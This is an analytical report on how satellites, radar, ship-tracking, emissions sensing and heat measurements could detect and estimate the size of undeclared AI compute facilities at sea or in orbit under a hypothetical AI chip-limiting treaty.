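# Detecting large compute facilities at sea and in orbit by national technical means

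## What must be detected, and what national technical means are

Developers train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres, on clusters of thousands of specialised chips that draw as much electricity as a town. Nearly all of these data centres are on land, but since 2015 a few companies have also run servers on the seabed, and in 2026 several firms announced plans for data centres in orbit.

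*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the strictest proposals for limiting AI chips by treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, whatever hardware provides it. No such agreement is in force. If one were, a party might still build a facility on the water, under it or in space and not declare it, despite a duty to do so. The question is whether the other parties could detect this breach from outside and tell how large it was.

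### The instruments

National technical means are a state's own instruments for checking whether another party is complying with a treaty, operated from outside that party's territory. The phrase appeared in the 1972 SALT I agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, where The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* says it was a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. American officials have since used the term less. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists noted that its abbreviation was no longer in the Defense Department's dictionary and that an Army manual had replaced it with "National Reconnaissance Office overhead systems". Writers on arms control and AI governance still use "national technical means".

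National technical means include many sensors besides cameras. Infrared sensors record heat. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from orbit at night and through cloud. Radars and telescopes on the ground find and track satellites, a task known as space surveillance. Hydrophones (underwater microphones) pick up the sound of ships and machinery, and receivers on land, at sea and in space intercept radio traffic. All of these have physical limits. A survey of verification technology from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists cloud, atmospheric turbulence and seismic noise among the conditions that degrade them.

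According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia collect most of the information they need to check arms control agreements by national technical means. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Applied to AI, that standard requires finding a cluster large enough to matter, though not every chip, before the cluster has finished its work. For a big training run, that probably means within weeks or months.

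AI governance researchers use the term "national technical means" more broadly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any method that needs little or no access from the suspected state, so it includes whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence as well as remote sensing and energy monitoring. Those sources might well expose a facility that no satellite could find. But informants and customs records are useful in much the same way wherever the chips end up, whereas the physical signs of a data centre change completely once it leaves land. The older, narrower sense is therefore the right one for studying how to detect facilities at sea and in orbit.

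States are also no longer the only ones with these instruments. Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across. Wasil and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite imagery to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections, and that a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, therefore put "public" technical means alongside national ones. The nearest example for AI is the catalogue of large data centres that the research group Epoch AI compiles from permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the catalogued sites house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch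 AI looked only for large and visible facilities, so this figure does not measure what a determined intelligence service could find.

### Detection, identification and sizing

Observing a compute facility from outside involves three tasks. Detection is noticing that an object exists, identification is establishing that it is a compute facility, and sizing is estimating its capacity. Each task relies on different evidence, and an observer can succeed at one and fail at the next.

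A hydrophone close enough to a submerged data centre could detect its hum, but the tone alone would do little to identify the source. Transformers in a data centre running on alternating current hum at twice the supply frequency, at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all emit energy in the same narrow band.

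Even an exact measurement of a site's power use does not show whether the site contains AI chips. A steady draw of 10 megawatts (MW) could come from an AI data center, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses also draw continuous loads of this order, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 in the United States alone.

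A facility can also be identified without being sized. The Chinese company Highlander has publicised the data centre it runs on the seabed off Hainan, so identifying it doesn't require a satellite. But Teague and colleagues could not establish its total power or the type of its processors, so its capacity in H100-equivalents is unknown. In orbit, the usual difficulty comes earlier, in identifying what has been detected. A radar can track a satellite for years without showing whether it carries computers or a communications relay. Sizing is often decisive under a treaty with a numerical limit, because a facility that has been detected and identified is still lawful if it holds fewer chips than the limit allows.

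### From chips to power to heat

No instrument outside a hull can count the chips inside, so observers have to estimate the number from the facility's electricity use. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 MW. The servers' ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies also draw power, as do the switches that connect the servers. Including these overheads, Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW for a 100,000-chip cluster, with 200 MW as a plausible upper figure if the builder uses denser, newer chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Koopmanschap and Barten give figures for smaller clusters.

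| Cluster | Electrical power | Power per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | about 6 MW | 1.2 kW | Scher and Thiergart |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | 1.0 kW | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 100,000 H100s, chips alone | about 70 MW | 0.7 kW | Teague and colleagues |
| 100,000 H100s with overheads | about 150 MW | 1.5 kW | Teague and colleagues |

These are round numbers, and the spread between them gives a fair idea of how imprecise the method is. An observer who measured 10 MW at a site full of H100s could estimate from about 6,700 to 10,000 chips, depending on the overhead assumed.

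Almost all of the electricity turns into heat. Chips do no mechanical work and send out very little energy as signals, so a cluster that draws 150 MW must shed close to 150 MW of heat, day and night. Observers who can measure this heat have a second way to estimate the cluster's power draw.

The conversion from power to computing capacity has a weakness that no better sensor can cure. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of improvement of about 1.6 times a year. If a facility draws power P, and its chips are t years newer than the H100, its capacity is roughly

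N = (P / p) × 1.6^t

An H100 draws between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts, including overheads. At 1 kilowatt each, a 10 MW site can run 10,000 H100s. If computing power per watt keeps growing about 1.6-fold a year, the same site would hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents with chips three years newer, and about 105,000 with chips five years newer. An observer can therefore estimate a site's capacity from its power only if they know the generation of its chips, which they must learn from other sources, such as sales records or export data.

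A strict limit can also cover facilities far too small to detect remotely. Sixteen H100s with their overheads need 16 to 24 kilowatts, about as much as 15 to 20 American homes use. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive outward sign even at 100 H100-equivalents, which fit in a 12-metre container. The proposal by Scher and colleagues combines intelligence gathering with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, rather than relying mainly on satellites.

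### Three places to put a cluster

A builder at sea or in orbit cannot connect to a nearby substation or put cooling towers behind the building. The substitute power and cooling systems produce most of the signs that an outside observer could look for.

A platform at the surface may float, like a barge or ship, or stand on the seabed with part of its structure above water. Its power comes through a submarine cable or from generators on board. Scher and Thiergart put the electrical output of US naval reactors, for example, at tens to low hundreds of megawatts, which is the range a big cluster needs. The platform can shed heat by pumping seawater past heat exchangers and returning it warmer, or by blowing hot air into the open. Highlander's partly submerged facility off Shanghai is a platform of the fixed kind. It began operating in May 2026 at 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned for the full build,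 and got more than 95 per cent of its electricity by cable from offshore wind. Highlander has not disclosed the hardware, but 2.3 MW would power roughly 1,500 to 2,300 H100s.

Sealed modules on the seabed have no structure above the surface. Highlander's Hainan modules are steel cylinders about 18 metres long, lying at a depth of about 35 metres, and a cable bundle from shore supplies electricity and data. In one type of design, dry nitrogen fills the capsule and fans carry heat from the servers to pipes of seawater. In the other, the servers sit in an electrically insulating liquid that passes the heat through the walls. Both use little energy for cooling. Microsoft's Project Natick, the first underwater data centre, spent 3 per cent of its power on cooling, where air-conditioning has historically taken 25 to 40 per cent in air-cooled facilities on land. Because water also blocks cameras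 and radar, an observer is left with the hum of the power equipment, any warmth that remains after mixing with the water above, and the ships that lay the cables and lower or lift the modules.

The orbital plans replace one building with many satellites, linked by laser so that their chips can work on the same task. SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to operate up to a million of them as an AI data centre. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists that filing in its references, along with Google's Project Suncatcher, an entry by Blue Origin and a five-year plan from China's main state space contractor. Solar panels supply the power, ideally in a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path whose plane keeps a fixed angle to the Sun. Some of these orbits stay in almost constant sunlight. Removing heat is harder, because there is no water or air to carry it off.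 A satellite has to radiate it as infrared light from panels called radiators. The solar panels and radiators are both on the outside of the spacecraft, and have to grow with the power the computers use. Unlike the sea, a vacuum does not dilute waste heat until it is hard to tell from ordinary variation in temperature.

### Expectations in the verification literature

Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance. The physical basis for this, set out in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, is that large-scale AI needs a great deal of hardware in large clusters, which makes computing power easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

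Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing among the methods a state can use unilaterally. They consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. However, their table of evasion techniques includes pumping heat into a large body of water. This is the normal way to cool a facility at sea, so infrared imaging is weakest there.

Scher and Thiergart rate the use of satellite images to detect data centres under construction as highly feasible, and ready in less than a year. They say images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may not always distinguish them from other industrial buildings, with cooling equipment as the most likely clue. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on cooling equipment. A 10 MW site on land needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres.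 This is largely why they consider satellite detection dependable above 10 MW and doubtful below, though they acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single open study. The threshold also assumes a building with visible cooling equipment. A data centre cooled by seawater does not need towers or chillers, and one in orbit has none, so the high feasibility rating cannot be assumed to hold at sea or in orbit.

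Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods, and warn that inspectors who relied on them to choose sites would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. They add that few companies have experience of building underwater, and that hiring one increases the number of people who might reveal the project. Teague and colleagues, who studied the seabed case in most detail, think a large underwater cluster could perhaps escape notice entirely while running, but that observers would be more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. They think a cheat would do better to build on land, underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

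Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onward, mainly because of distributed training, in which separate clusters work together on one model. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing only about 6 MW, could replace one site of 100,000. They accept that searching for data centres may work if the agreement covers only sites with more than 50,000 chips.

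Finally, a facility's size reveals little about its use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect unilateral methods to reveal the broad features of a rival's activity, such as its investment in computing and power, but not the computations themselves. A good estimate of a platform's capacity could show whether it exceeds a limit on cluster size, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

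## Satellite images and ship tracking of floating facilities

Cameras and radar can observe a platform at the surface but not a module on the seabed. In December 2026, there was little to look for. Highlander's 2.3 MW platform off Shanghai was running, an American start-up was about to deploy a 30 kW prototype in the Pacific, and the much larger projects that shipbuilders had announced were still designs.

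### Built and announced projects

Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, intends to moor two 50 MW units on a river in Texas with the developer Mousterian. *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (Giella, 2026) gives 2028 as the expected start. The basic design was nearly done on 1 December, but no tenant had signed, according to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026). Samsung also has a 200 MW design, which the American Bureau of Shipping approved in principle in August, according to gCaptain's *ABS and Samsung Heavy Industries Advance 50 MW and 200 MW Floating Data Center Designs* (2026). Such an approval means that a ship-classification body considers a concept feasible under its rules, whether or not anyone has ordered the vessel.

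The Singaporean yard group Seatrium has the same kind of approval for a 30 MW barge made up of six 5 MW modules (MarineLink, *Bureau Veritas Gives Blessing to Seatrium's 30MW Floating Data Center*, 2026). A Japanese consortium led by the shipping line NYK announced its concept without disclosing a capacity, site or timetable (MarineLink, *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports*, 2026). The start-up Atomarine proposes barges of 75 to 100 MW, moored side by side next to a gas-fired power vessel that a nuclear one could later replace. Its website shows the platforms only in computer renderings.

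Panthalassa, a start-up in Portland, Oregon, builds small units that drift. Its Ocean-3 is a steel vessel 52 metres long and 8 metres wide. Waves drive seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water spins a turbine as it flows out. The vessel carries graphics processors and a satellite link but has no anchor or cable. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reported on 4 December that the vessel had reached its last stop before going to sea. The company opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, in November, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026).

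| Project | Capacity | Mooring | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Heavy, Texas | 2 × 50 MW | Riverbank | Basic design nearly done, no tenant |
| Samsung Heavy, larger design | 200 MW | Not stated | Approval in principle |
| Seatrium | 30 MW | Jetty | Approval in principle |
| NYK consortium | Undisclosed | Port quay | Concept |
| Atomarine | 75–100 MW per barge, up to 450 MW per site | Coastal waters | Concept |
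| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | About 30 kW | None | Built, about to go to sea |
| Panthalassa Ocean-4 | About 200 kW | None | Planned for 2027 |

### How analysts size a data centre on land

The best-documented way of estimating a data centre's capacity from orbit relies on its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps.

Analysts first have to find the site. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. When it knows only the county, its staff search free satellite images for cleared land and large new buildings. They found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way and confirmed it by comparing its buildings with those of a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

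Analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Counting the fans requires images with pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller.

The next step turns the cooling equipment into megawatts. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The power that the computers use, or IT power, is then

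IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From these, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document.

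Finally, the analysts divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead)

For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74. At that rate, 100 MW would run about 57,000 chips that draw 1 kilowatt each. If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the opening date. It then converts the total to H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds.

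Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, as the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But it tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the error on unfamiliar equipment could well be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to what were actually air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

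404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimated coverage of the world's AI computing capacity as 15 per cent in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, the estimate had grown to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares satellite images with statements by companies and utilities about two sites. The first is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August.

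The second case is Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. The author identified three substations at the site and inferred that one could supply about 150 MW, because it was roughly the same size as another whose planned capacity the local utility had published. The utility's later figures matched this estimate. Estimates based on the cooling equipment covered a much wider range, from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

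FAS concludes that photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding unknown data centres, because the buildings look too generic. At sea the background is mostly empty, so a large platform a few kilometres offshore is easy to notice, even if its purpose is not obvious.

### Sizing a hull without fans

Samsung's and Atomarine's designs use seawater cooling, so they lack the fans or towers that Epoch AI counts. On land, Amazon Web Services' standard halls also have no obvious fans outside. They can hold tens of thousands of chips, but Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover them.

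An analyst could instead estimate power capacity roughly from the size of the vessel. Khazna's plan for Ajman puts 100 MW on 100,000 square metres, or 1 kilowatt per square metre. The 10 MW building that Koopmanschap and Barten describe covers 2,000 square metres, or 5 kilowatts per square metre. At these densities, a barge with 5,000 square metres of deck would hold 5 to 25 MW on one level and 20 to 100 MW on four. A photograph from above shows only the top level. Shadows give the height of the structure above the water, but they do not show how much of the hull contains servers rather than ballast, fuel or empty space.

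Power equipment is a better guide. The output of any generators on board limits what the computers can draw. If the electricity comes from shore, the analyst can estimate the supply from the substation on land, as FAS did in Memphis. However, FAS relied on published data about a similar substation, and a state hiding a facility would not publish such data. Samsung's 50 MW design could use either source, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* (2026), so a cable to the quay does not rule out generators in the hull.

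Standard designs could make the task easier. If Seatrium built many barges from identical 5 MW modules, an analyst who knew the design could count modules much as Epoch AI counts fans. FAS points out that images taken during construction can show how many rows of racks a hall will contain, and images of a barge being built in an open dock might also reveal its layout. Observers may have little time to take them. A Samsung executive told reporters the company could finish a floating data centre nearly a year sooner than a comparable project on land.

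### Radar contacts and missing beacons

Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. The European Sentinel-2 pair photographs the same place every five days with 10-metre pixels, enough to show a large barge but not the equipment on its deck. Commercial satellites take much sharper pictures, but of smaller areas, so someone usually has to choose where to point them.

A SAR satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it can work at night and through cloud. A calm sea reflects most of the energy away from the satellite, while a metal hull sends much of it back and shows up as a bright spot. Europe's free Sentinel-1 radar images have a resolution of about 20 metres. Each satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so a pair covers the same coastal waters about every six days.

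Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). According to *Unsupervised Port Berth Localization from Automatic Identification System Data*, AIS is mandatory for ships above 300 gross tons in international waters, ships above 500 tons on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Comparing radar detections with AIS broadcasts reveals ships that have not identified themselves.

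The largest public comparison of this kind comes from Global Fishing Watch and its partners. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) analysed 2 petabytes of Sentinel images from 2017 to 2021 and 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered more than 15 per cent of the ocean, an area that contains over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea.

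Their software first flagged any pixel much brighter than the water around it. If x is the brightness of the pixel, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the background, the test was

x > μ + nσ

with n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then discarded false alarms and estimated each vessel's length, with a typical error of about 22 metres. The system detected more than 95 per cent of vessels over 50 metres long and around 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres. Below 25 metres the rate fell steeply.

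Matching the contacts to beacons is difficult because a ship rarely transmits at the moment the radar passes over. The researchers used a year of AIS records to estimate where a ship of a given class and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a transmission. They scored every pairing of a contact and a beacon by this probability, how closely the two lengths agreed, and the chance that the radar would have detected the ship. The software accepted the best pairings first, and any contact left unmatched counted as "not publicly tracked".

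Between 72 and 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were untracked, as was 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessel activity. On average, about 30,000 vessels were untracked at any one time. Some of these may have been broadcasting in places where satellites receive AIS poorly. A contact without an AIS signal therefore justifies a closer look, but such contacts are far too common to count as evidence of a hidden facility.

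To find fixed structures, Paolo and colleagues combined all the radar images from six months and took the median brightness of each pixel, which removed ships that moved. They found about 28,000 offshore structures at the end of 2021. Wind turbines in the main wind regions made up 48 per cent and oil structures in the main oil regions 38 per cent. The other 14 per cent, about 3,900 structures, included piers, power lines, fish farms, and turbines and oil structures outside those regions. The classifier had no category for data centres, so it would probably have put a compute platform in this mixed group or among the oil structures.

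The survey would have missed most of the floating projects announced so far. It excluded everything within 1 kilometre of the shore, which is where Samsung, Seatrium and NYK want to moor their barges. Sentinel-1 does not cover most of the open ocean, where Panthalassa wants its units to drift. The filter that removed fixed objects from the count of ships also removed vessels anchored for a long time. These gaps are mostly due to the limits of a free global survey rather than of radar itself, since a state with its own radar satellites could image harbours and distant waters whenever it chose.

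Satellite radar has already detected vessels far from land. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, matched radar contacts to AIS in two areas of open ocean. They estimated that vessels without beacons accounted for about 35 per cent of longline fishing north of Madagascar and 10 per cent near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. For harbours, the more recent berth-localisation study derives the positions of berths from free AIS data, because port records are often incomplete. An analyst could use these positions to look for berths that a single hull has occupied for months.

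### Telling a compute barge from its neighbours

After finding a large vessel that stays in one place, an analyst has to rule out more common explanations. Gas production vessels are usually the easiest to recognize, because they have a flare stack and dense process piping and need a pipeline or visiting tankers to take the gas away. Ship traffic can also help identify them. Paolo and colleagues counted about 4.1 million hours of vessel activity around oil platforms in 2021 and 792,500 around wind turbines. Dividing by their counts of structures gives roughly 390 hours a year for each oil structure and 60 for each turbine. A compute barge has no product to ship, and one powered by cable needs no regular fuel deliveries, so its traffic should look more like a turbine's.

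Power ships, which carry a power plant and sell electricity to the shore, are harder to rule out. A power ship and a compute barge with its own generators can both have exhaust stacks, transformers and a heavy cable to the quay, and a photograph can't show which way the current flows. The same companies may soon build both. The Straits Times' *Seatrium, Karpowership to develop floating power, digital infrastructure solutions in Singapore* (2026) reports an October agreement that covers power ships, floating data centres and "hybrid vessels". Seatrium already operates a remotely controlled platform that first exported electricity to Singapore's grid in 2026 (Marine Technology News, *Seatrium Powers First Electricity Export to Singapore Grid from Floating Platform*, 2026). The platform has gas-handling equipment and stacked batteries, and from above, rows of battery cabinets could easily be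 mistaken for server modules.

The surroundings sometimes help identify what a floating facility is used for. Atomarine plans to put a power vessel beside the barges it supplies, without a grid connection on land. An analyst who saw a large power vessel running there could conclude that the barges were using the electricity. Computing would be one of few plausible uses, along with industrial processes such as desalination.

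Converted ships will probably remain the most ambiguous floating facilities. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines wants to build a new ship or convert an old one to serve as a data centre moored in port, with power from the shore or a separate vessel, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). A converted cargo ship could look much like any idle ship at a quay. An analyst would have little reason to suspect it from an image unless they had noticed the conversion work or new electrical equipment on the quay. Thermal images might show whether the ship was releasing heat, but not whether AI chips produced it.

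### One platform or hundreds of drifting nodes

A single 100 MW platform is large enough for radar to detect reliably, and it stays in place. A company could also spread the same power over many small nodes, such as 500 of Panthalassa's planned Ocean-4 units or about 3,300 of its current Ocean-3 units. The Scottish company Mocean Energy has tested a 10 kW unit at sea and wants to build 500 kW nodes, 200 of which would provide 100 MW.

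A single Ocean-3 node is a very small facility. After overheads, its 30 kilowatts could run at most 20 to 30 H100s, only slightly more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

A Panthalassa node is also hard to detect because most of it is under water, with a white float on top. If the float is as wide as the vessel, at 8 metres, it is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel and well below the 15 metres under which Paolo and colleagues missed most vessels. Its steel would make it easier to detect, since a strong reflector can be visible even when it is smaller than a pixel. But rough water also sends back strong radar echoes, which can hide a small target, and Panthalassa wants to operate where waves are persistent. Mocean's chief executive was speaking about the view from land when he said that its low-lying nodes "would basically be invisible".

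A fleet would be easier to detect than any one of its members. Panthalassa's nodes steer themselves to stay within a designated area (Turoczy, 2026, *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*). If 500 of them shared an area of 10,000 square kilometres, and the radar picked up only one in five, it would record about 100 contacts. That is nearly 20 times the number of false alarms expected, since Paolo and colleagues put their rate at no more than 5.4 per 10,000 square kilometres. The contacts would also stay in the same area month after month, far from port, without behaving like a fishing fleet. Detection would require radar coverage of that area, which Sentinel-1 generally does not provide.

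The fleet's capacity could be easier to estimate than the platform's. Nodes from an assembly line are nearly identical, so an analyst who knew the output of one could multiply it by the number at sea. The analyst could get a second count from the nodes leaving the factory. Panthalassa's factory is on land, where satellites can photograph it repeatedly, and vessels 52 metres long are difficult to move out unnoticed.

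## Power supply and waste heat at sea

Nearly all of a data centre's electricity turns into heat, so an offshore cluster that draws 100 MW, enough for about 67,000 to 100,000 H100s, also sheds about 100 MW of heat. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* gives a modelled ratio of total power to computing power of about 1.1, which would leave roughly 91 MW for the computers and 9 MW for pumps and other support equipment.

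A platform that generates its own electricity sheds much more heat than one that imports it, because generation wastes some of the fuel's energy as heat. A gas turbine at 40 per cent efficiency burns 250 MW of fuel to produce 100 MW of electricity, and most of the other 150 MW leaves as hot exhaust. The computers turn the electricity into heat, which ends up in the cooling water.

### Gas turbines

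Ships carry natural gas as a very cold liquid. Burning a kilogram of it releases about 50 megajoules (MJ), so a 100 MW cluster needs

fuel per day = (250 MJ/s × 86,400 s) / 50 MJ/kg ≈ 430 tonnes

A large carrier holds about 174,000 cubic metres, or 78,000 tonnes, which would last about six months. If the carrier stayed beside the platform as a floating fuel store, an observer might see only two deliveries a year. A small tanker carrying 7,500 cubic metres would have to come about every eight days.

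Even a complete record of fuel deliveries would not establish the cluster's size, because power plants differ in efficiency. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, can be 55 per cent efficient. At that efficiency, it would generate nearly 140 MW from the same 430 tonnes a day. Some platforms would need no fuel deliveries. The British company Orcadian Energy plans a 200 MW data centre on a North Sea platform that would burn gas from the company's own fields, according to ServerNews' *Британская Orcadian построит в Северном море автономный 200-МВт ЦОД* (2026).

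Gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides (NOx). Satellites can detect one of these, nitrogen dioxide, because it absorbs sunlight at known wavelengths. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide to monitor the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with a computing power demand of nearly 1 gigawatt (GW) in July 2026. The measurements come from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour with pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

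A single TEMPO image is too noisy for this purpose, so the researchers rotated each image to align the wind direction, averaged two weeks of images and subtracted a background recorded before the turbines arrived. They then multiplied the amount of gas across the plume by the wind speed to get an emission rate. When they tested the method on seven American power plants with sensors in their stacks, its results were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they scaled up their Colossus 2 estimates accordingly.

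The first plume detected over Memphis, in December 2025, corresponded to emissions of about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026, or 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour of capacity for turbines without catalysts to remove the gas. At that rate, a 100 MW plant at sea would emit about 93 kilograms an hour. The random error in a single two-week estimate was 213 kilograms an hour, more than twice the plant's emissions. If the errors were independent, an analyst would need nearly two years of data to reduce the error in the average to a third of the signal. The open sea has a cleaner background than Memphis, which should help, although ships also emit nitrogen oxides.

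Catalysts would make a plant much harder to detect. The permit for 41 permanent turbines at the Colossus 2 plant, all with catalysts, implied emissions of about 47 kilograms an hour for the entire site, which Gauld and colleagues say their method could not have detected. Nitrogen dioxide can therefore reveal a very large plant with poor emission controls, but it is a bad guide to capacity, since a low reading could mean little power or good catalysts. TEMPO also covers only North America. Similar sensors on satellites in low orbit cover the globe, but they pass about once a day rather than every hour.

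### Wind, waves, reactors and cables

Offshore wind turbines produce no exhaust, but they are easy to see. A 15 MW turbine at a good site generates 40 to 50 per cent of its maximum output over a year, so an average of 100 MW requires 14 to 17 of them. At a typical density of 5 MW of capacity per square kilometre, they would occupy 40 to 50 square kilometres. An analyst could count the turbines, estimate their rating from rotor size and calculate the most power they could supply on average.

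A wind-powered facility needs backup for calm periods, because interrupting a training run is expensive. Covering three calm days at 100 MW would take 7,200 megawatt-hours of storage, or more than 1,400 batteries the size of a shipping container. A grid connection is much simpler. Teague and colleagues report that Highlander's Shanghai facility takes the last few per cent of its electricity from the grid. A grid connection also weakens the estimate from turbine numbers, because it could supply a larger cluster than the turbines can. Wind farms are also common in coastal waters, and the turbines don't show who uses the electricity.

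Wave power is the hardest power source to detect. Panthalassa's drifting nodes burn no fuel and have no cable, so an observer can detect only the nodes themselves.

A marine reactor would run for years without refuelling and have no exhaust stack, so it would show fewer signs above the water than any other power source. *Pathways to nuclear data center*, a study by the American Bureau of Shipping, calls floating nuclear-powered data centres an excellent match for the next generation of such facilities. But a reactor would also make the strongest warm plume. At about 33 per cent efficiency, it must produce 300 MW of heat to generate 100 MW of electricity. The plant's condensers put 200 MW of this into the sea, and the computers add the other 100 MW.

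If a facility draws its power through a cable from shore, an analyst can look for the substation on land and trace the lines that feed it. The cable itself is a poor guide to the facility's size, since Teague and colleagues note that submarine power cables routinely carry gigawatts. A barge can also use an existing power station, and TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model* describes a plan to dock Samsung's barges near thermal or nuclear plants. A 1,000 MW nuclear station already puts about 2,000 MW of heat into its cooling water, so a 100 MW barge next to it would add only 5 per cent to that heat.

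| Supply for 100 MW | Heat into the sea | Signs visible from above | Guide to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | About 100 MW, plus 150 MW into the air | Hot stacks, fuel ships, possibly nitrogen dioxide | Fuel use, if the efficiency is known |
| Offshore wind | About 100 MW | 14 to 17 large turbines | Number and size of turbines |
| Wave power | About 100 MW, spread over thousands of nodes | The nodes | Number of nodes |
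| Marine reactor | About 300 MW | A reactor vessel, a warm plume | Reactor rating |
| Cable from shore | About 100 MW | Substation on land | Substation equipment |

### How much the water warms

The warming depends on how much water the heat is mixed into. Each second, a current flowing at speed *u* carries a volume *u* × *w* × *h* past the facility, where *w* is the width of the warmed water and *h* is the depth over which the heat mixes. Multiplying by the density of the water gives its mass, and multiplying by the specific heat gives the energy needed to warm it by one degree. The temperature rise is therefore

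ΔT = P / (ρ c u w h)

- P is the heat rejected, in watts
- ρ is the density of the water, about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre in the sea
- c is the specific heat, about 3,900 joules per kilogram per degree for seawater
- u is the current speed, in metres per second
- w is the plume width, in metres
- h is the mixing depth, in metres.

For seawater, ρ × c is about 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree. The formula assumes that the heat mixes evenly and that none of it has yet escaped into the air.

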